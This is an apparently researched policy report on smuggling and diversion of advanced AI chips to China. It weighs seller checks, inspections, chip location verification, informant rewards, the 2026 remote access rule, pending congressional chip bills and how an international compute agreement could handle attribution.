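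Only some of the chips Megaspeed imported are under suspicion. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, and Epoch considers it possible that none of those went to China.

Court records can also lower a total. Epoch counts only 1,776 of the roughly 7,000 chips in the Texas scheme, the number that the plea deal indicates reached China. It also counts Megaspeed and the front company in the Super Micro indictment separately. Prosecutors have since alleged that one of the defendants in the Super Micro case ordered servers for Megaspeed, so Epoch may have counted some chips twice.

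### Checks by sellers

A seller can ask a new customer for its share register, trace each owner to a person or public body, and compare the names with government lists. It can then ask who will use the hardware and whether the customer has a building with enough power to run it. These checks are most useful against shell-like affiliates and intermediaries with no obvious business of their own.

These checks mainly take staff time, but in China they also carry a legal risk, since Decree 834 may expose companies to punishment for asking questions. Their two weaknesses are that a seller loses money whenever it finds a reason to refuse a sale, and that it usually sees only the next company in the chain.

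The server maker 2CRSi, an Nvidia partner, shows how long that chain can be. Deutscher reports that a company called Topmost describes itself on its website as an authorised 2CRSi reseller. Topmost is reportedly linked to a Californian businessman whom prosecutors have charged with smuggling chips. If Topmost sold a server, Nvidia would have checked 2CRSi and 2CRSi would have checked Topmost, but only Topmost would have dealt with the buyer.

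Sellers also sometimes notice what officials miss. In October 2026, 2CRSi disclosed a grand jury subpoena about a client and said "we ourselves had reported" that client to the authorities. C4ADS wants companies to treat compliance as a continuing duty and governments to verify users after the sale. These later checks would matter most for a customer growing as fast as Megaspeed did.

### Presumptions about ownership and headquarters

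A presumption lets officials or exporters act on one fact that is easy to establish, without proving what the customer intends. For example, the suspended Affiliates Rule uses a listed company's 50% stake in the customer, and the headquarters rule uses the location of the customer's ultimate parent.

Aivres is an example of why a shareholding test may be weaker than a headquarters test. According to Asia Times, Inspur's publicly traded arm named Aivres as its wholly owned American distributor in August 2023, then stopped mentioning it in its next annual report. A Chinese financial columnist says Aivres went from being that arm's subsidiary to being its sister company. Other Chinese commentators claim that China Greatwall Technology Group, a central state-owned enterprise, now controls Aivres completely, but they cite no official announcement. Greatwall is not on the Entity List. If the claim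 is true, the state's control of Aivres has grown while Aivres's visible tie to a blacklisted company has weakened. A 50% test that counts only owners on the Entity List would miss Greatwall, but a headquarters test would not.

The headquarters rule can still fail when a buyer's paperwork names a parent company outside China. Nvidia treated Megaspeed as Singaporean because its registered owner was a company owned by a Singaporean. BIS could reduce this problem by presuming that a buyer is Chinese if its managers, money and customers are mostly in China, and letting the buyer prove otherwise. That would also burden the many real Singaporean companies with Chinese staff and clients.

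### Inspections and the people to carry them out

Visiting the declared site to check that the chips are there is one of the few measures that can show diversion directly, but it takes trained inspectors. In 2024 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. Lawmakers at a congressional hearing in February 2026 were concerned that BIS had too few agents and analysts, according to *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026). Most of the 90-odd enforcement officers BIS has since announced will probably investigate cases inside the United States.

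A small team can check a large site by sampling chips at random. Suppose an exporter gives BIS the serial numbers of every chip it sent, and 10% of those chips are missing. An inspector who asks to see 30 chosen at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, ten requests would give a 99% chance. The owner might have an innocent explanation, such as a second warehouse, but would have to show the inspector that warehouse.

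Inspection fails if the inspector only counts boxes, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to exploit that weakness. Reading each processor's identity while it is running would make such deception harder. An inspector who visits on installation day also cannot tell where the servers will be a month later. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the servers were properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled.

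For this reason, the wording of the Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills now before Congress, could matter a great deal. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits" among the acceptable safeguards. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a company could prepare for a periodic visit, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear ones are. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the sampling example supports the point, because the odds hold only if nobody knows in advance which chips the inspector will ask for or has time to bring them back.

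### Chips that confirm where they are

Location verification would let a computer do part of the inspector's job. One version uses the time a message takes to travel:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends a random number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. Relaying the message through another computer adds delay, so it can't make the chip seem closer than it is.

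A slow reply is harder to interpret because either distance or a busy network can cause it. A disconnected chip gives no reply, which is suspicious but does not reveal where the chip is. The method also fails if someone extracts a chip's key and installs it in a computer near the trusted server.

Location verification targets the route investigators suspect in the Megaspeed case, in which a buyer imports chips into an unrestricted country and then moves them. It does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they should be. It also cannot distinguish a civilian data centre from a military one in the same city.

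Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether chip tracking is ready. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster said Nvidia never put its view in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine. The two positions may still be compatible, since one company could be able to build a feature that is untested across the industry.

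The bill would not necessarily require any of this, because it would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, statements by the companies involved and signals from the chip. If the department accepted statements, the safeguard would again depend on what buyers say about themselves. The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism, so chips might ship without one until the end of 2027. The mechanism would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch believes are already in China unless those chips still depended on Nvidia for software updates.

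Buyers may also dislike a chip that communicates with an American server. The Chinese government has already questioned Nvidia about supposed backdoors in the H20, and a tracking requirement would give Beijing a better argument for buying from Huawei.

### Rewards for informants

Somebody in a smuggling scheme usually knows where the servers went. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would set up a programme to reward people who report export violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases of financial misconduct. At those rates, an informant would have received $14 million to $42 million of the $140 million that Cadence agreed to pay for its sales to a Chinese military university.

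Such payments cost the government little because the offender's penalty funds them. They are most useful against large companies, which have many employees and enough money to pay a penalty. If the offender is a Hong Kong shell company with no money, there may be nothing to share. An employee in mainland China would also take a serious personal risk by reporting to Washington. Sorting useful reports from false ones by rivals or dismissed staff would require more analysts, and BIS is already short of them.

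Informants could help more with attribution than any of the technical measures. A serial number can show that a server is in Beijing, but an employee might know who ordered it.

### Singapore and Malaysia

American officials need local help to enter a building in Johor or obtain a bank record in Singapore. The June 2025 visit to Megaspeed was joint, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said Singapore is still in discussions with US authorities. But AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that he also distinguished Singapore's inquiry from the American one, saying Singapore was examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws, which do not incorporate American export controls.

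Malaysia has gone further, at least in law. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Moving a server to China without telling the Malaysian authorities can therefore be an offence under Malaysian law, which gives the country's customs officers their own reason to act.

Sharing customs data would be a cheap next step. Malaysia and the United States could test whether smuggling explains the gap in the server statistics by comparing serial numbers on American export declarations with those on goods leaving Malaysian ports. The difficulty is political, because data centres bring Malaysia investment, many of their customers are Chinese, and those customers may move to a neighbouring country if the government searches their equipment too aggressively.

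### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad, and the rental generally required no export licence. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

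Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule does not regulate logging in, and it leaves much of the 2009 opinion in place.

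According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The 2,304 Blackwell chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta are nearly seven times that limit. A customer just below the limit could still train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about a year, but would fall far behind competitors with tens of thousands of chips.

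Other provisions deal with obvious ways around the limit:

- BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network as if they were one.
- The requirement also applies when an operator changes its customers after the chips arrive, even if the chips' current holder was not part of the original sale.
- Putting American chips inside a foreign-made server does not remove them from the rule, however small their share of its value.
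- Operators that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The last provision relies on operators wanting more American chips. An operator that already has enough, or expects to buy from Huawei, has less to fear. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so an operator might challenge them. The rule also depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. They can ask for a passport or a company number, but a Chinese customer may rent through an intermediary, as others have done to buy servers.

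The rule governs exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power to regulate remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted users and notes that the bill would require cloud companies to run more checks on customers.

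The new rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil has already disrupted trade. Nvidia has reportedly halted server shipments to the first four countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reports that Dell and Super Micro had told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. If Nvidia stopped all orders, it went further than the rule, which lets buyers without an American parent apply for a licence. The disruption also affects local companies with no Chinese customers.

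Like the earlier chip controls, the remote access rule applies whether or not the Chinese state is involved. This makes it much easier to enforce than a rule based on state ownership, but it also means that a hospital software company faces the same restrictions as a missile designer until BIS grants it a licence.

### The chip bills before Congress

By 8 December 2026, the text of the annual defence bill included three chip bills, and Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Sponsors attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

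| Bill | Main effect | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | H200s are a generation older |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a mechanism to detect illegal diversion | The Commerce Department can choose the mechanism |
| Match Act | Tightens controls on chipmaking tools for China | Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt |

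Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the first bill as the centrepiece. It would change little immediately, because BIS already presumes that it will refuse Blackwell licences, but it would stop the administration from relaxing that policy the way it relaxed the policy for the H200. The exemption for existing factories, reported in 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), protects Samsung and SK, Korean companies that make memory chips in China.

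The Match Act would most directly affect the companies around Huawei. SiCarrier and the Shenzhen factories do not need smuggled Nvidia chips, and neither location verification nor the remote access rule would affect them.

### Should every state-linked buyer face refusal?

BIS could presume denial for any Chinese buyer with a documented tie to the state, and the security argument for doing so is reasonable. BIS cannot see what a buyer does with a chip inside China, and a state shareholder may be able to pass computing power to the armed forces without leaving a record. If BIS waited for proof of state direction, it would approve nearly every application, because that proof almost never becomes public.

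State shareholding is a poor way to identify dangerous buyers, however. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 chip buyers, refusing everyone with a state shareholder would turn away four independent buyers for each one the state had directed. Among the largest private owners in China, 78% have a direct or indirect state tie, so the policy would come close to banning sales to big Chinese companies. It would also allow sales to a small private trader with no state tie who planned to resell the chips to a military university.

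If Beijing can command any Chinese company, restricting China as a whole makes more sense than looking for state shareholders. The AI Overwatch Act takes roughly this countrywide approach to Blackwell chips.

Opponents of tighter controls point to the cost for American companies. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the defence bill should pass without its chip provisions because they would harm the American chip industry. At $30,000 each, the 879,000 chips BIS had approved for China by May 2026 would be worth about $26 billion. CNAS (2026) responded to this kind of argument in May, saying that chips are scarce, so every one sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of them elsewhere and loses little, but the CNAS argument weakens if supply catches up with demand. Beijing has also kept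 out most of the licensed H200s so far, so US policy is not the only reason Nvidia is losing those sales.

The risk that controls will speed up China's switch to domestic chips is harder to judge. If Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia chips, they will spend more on Huawei's, and Huawei can use the money to improve. But Huawei is currently limited by production rather than demand. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Chinese government also pushes companies towards domestic chips regardless of US policy. Access to American chips may even have made the switch easier. The Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times argued that Aivres gave Inspur time to move to Chinese chips while keeping its business supplied.

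The licensing decision matters at least as much as smuggling. In January, CNAS (2026) calculated that the new policy would permit exports with about twice the computing power of the chips Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. If all 879,000 chips approved by May arrived, they would also exceed Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled up to the end of 2025. A government that polices intermediaries strictly but approves sales on that scale limits who gets the chips more than it limits China's total computing power.

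### What an international agreement would have to settle

No international agreement limits computing power. The reported agenda for the AI talks between the United States and China planned for September 2026 covered cyberattacks, shared warnings about threats and the copying of American models. If governments agreed on a limit, they would have to decide what happens when a private company breaks it.

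Under the general law of state responsibility, China would not be responsible for a company's purchase unless a state body had directed it or the company was using governmental authority. An agreement that relied on this law would be easy to evade, because a government could leave the buying to companies, give no written orders and deny involvement. To prove otherwise, the other side would need the kind of evidence that investigators have failed to find in nearly every case so far.

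Treaties can set a different rule for state responsibility. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for national activities in space, whether public bodies or private companies carry them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the member itself may not do. An agreement on computing power could copy either one. Under the first approach, a smuggled cluster in Shenzhen would be China's breach no matter who owned it. Under the second, China would be in breach only if it had failed to pass and enforce a law against such smuggling. That would be much easier to establish, using customs records and prosecutions, than whether the state had given secret instructions.

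Governing AI by controlling computing power would require China to accept a major change, since buying restricted chips is currently legal there. China might agree to police its companies under limits that also bound American companies, but it has no reason to enforce export controls aimed at itself.

Monitoring could make ownership less important still. Nuclear inspectors check how much material a country has, using a simple balance that would also suit chips:

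*expected stock = opening stock + imports + production − exports − chips retired*

Suppose a country declares a million chips, imports 200,000, makes 300,000, exports none and retires 100,000. It should then have 1.4 million. If inspectors can find only 1.3 million, the country has to explain the missing 100,000, and nobody needs to know whether a ministry or a trader took them.

The amount of computing power a country already has would be the hardest figure to establish. Epoch's estimate of smuggled computing power spans a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as all the computing power it thinks China acquired legally. A country could leave a large stock of chips out of its first declaration, and inspectors would have no reliable record to check the declaration against. Location signals would not help with smuggled chips that stay offline. They would help with Huawei's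 chips only if China built the same feature into them and let foreigners check the replies.

Attribution would still matter after inspectors had found a breach. If a private trader hid 5,000 chips from the Chinese authorities, the sensible response would be to ask Beijing to seize them. If a ministry hid them, the United States would have to consider whether other sites existed and whether to remain in the agreement. Inspectors could not distinguish these cases by serial numbers and response times, but they might by Beijing's conduct after the discovery, since a deceived government would have good reason to open the site and hand over the records.
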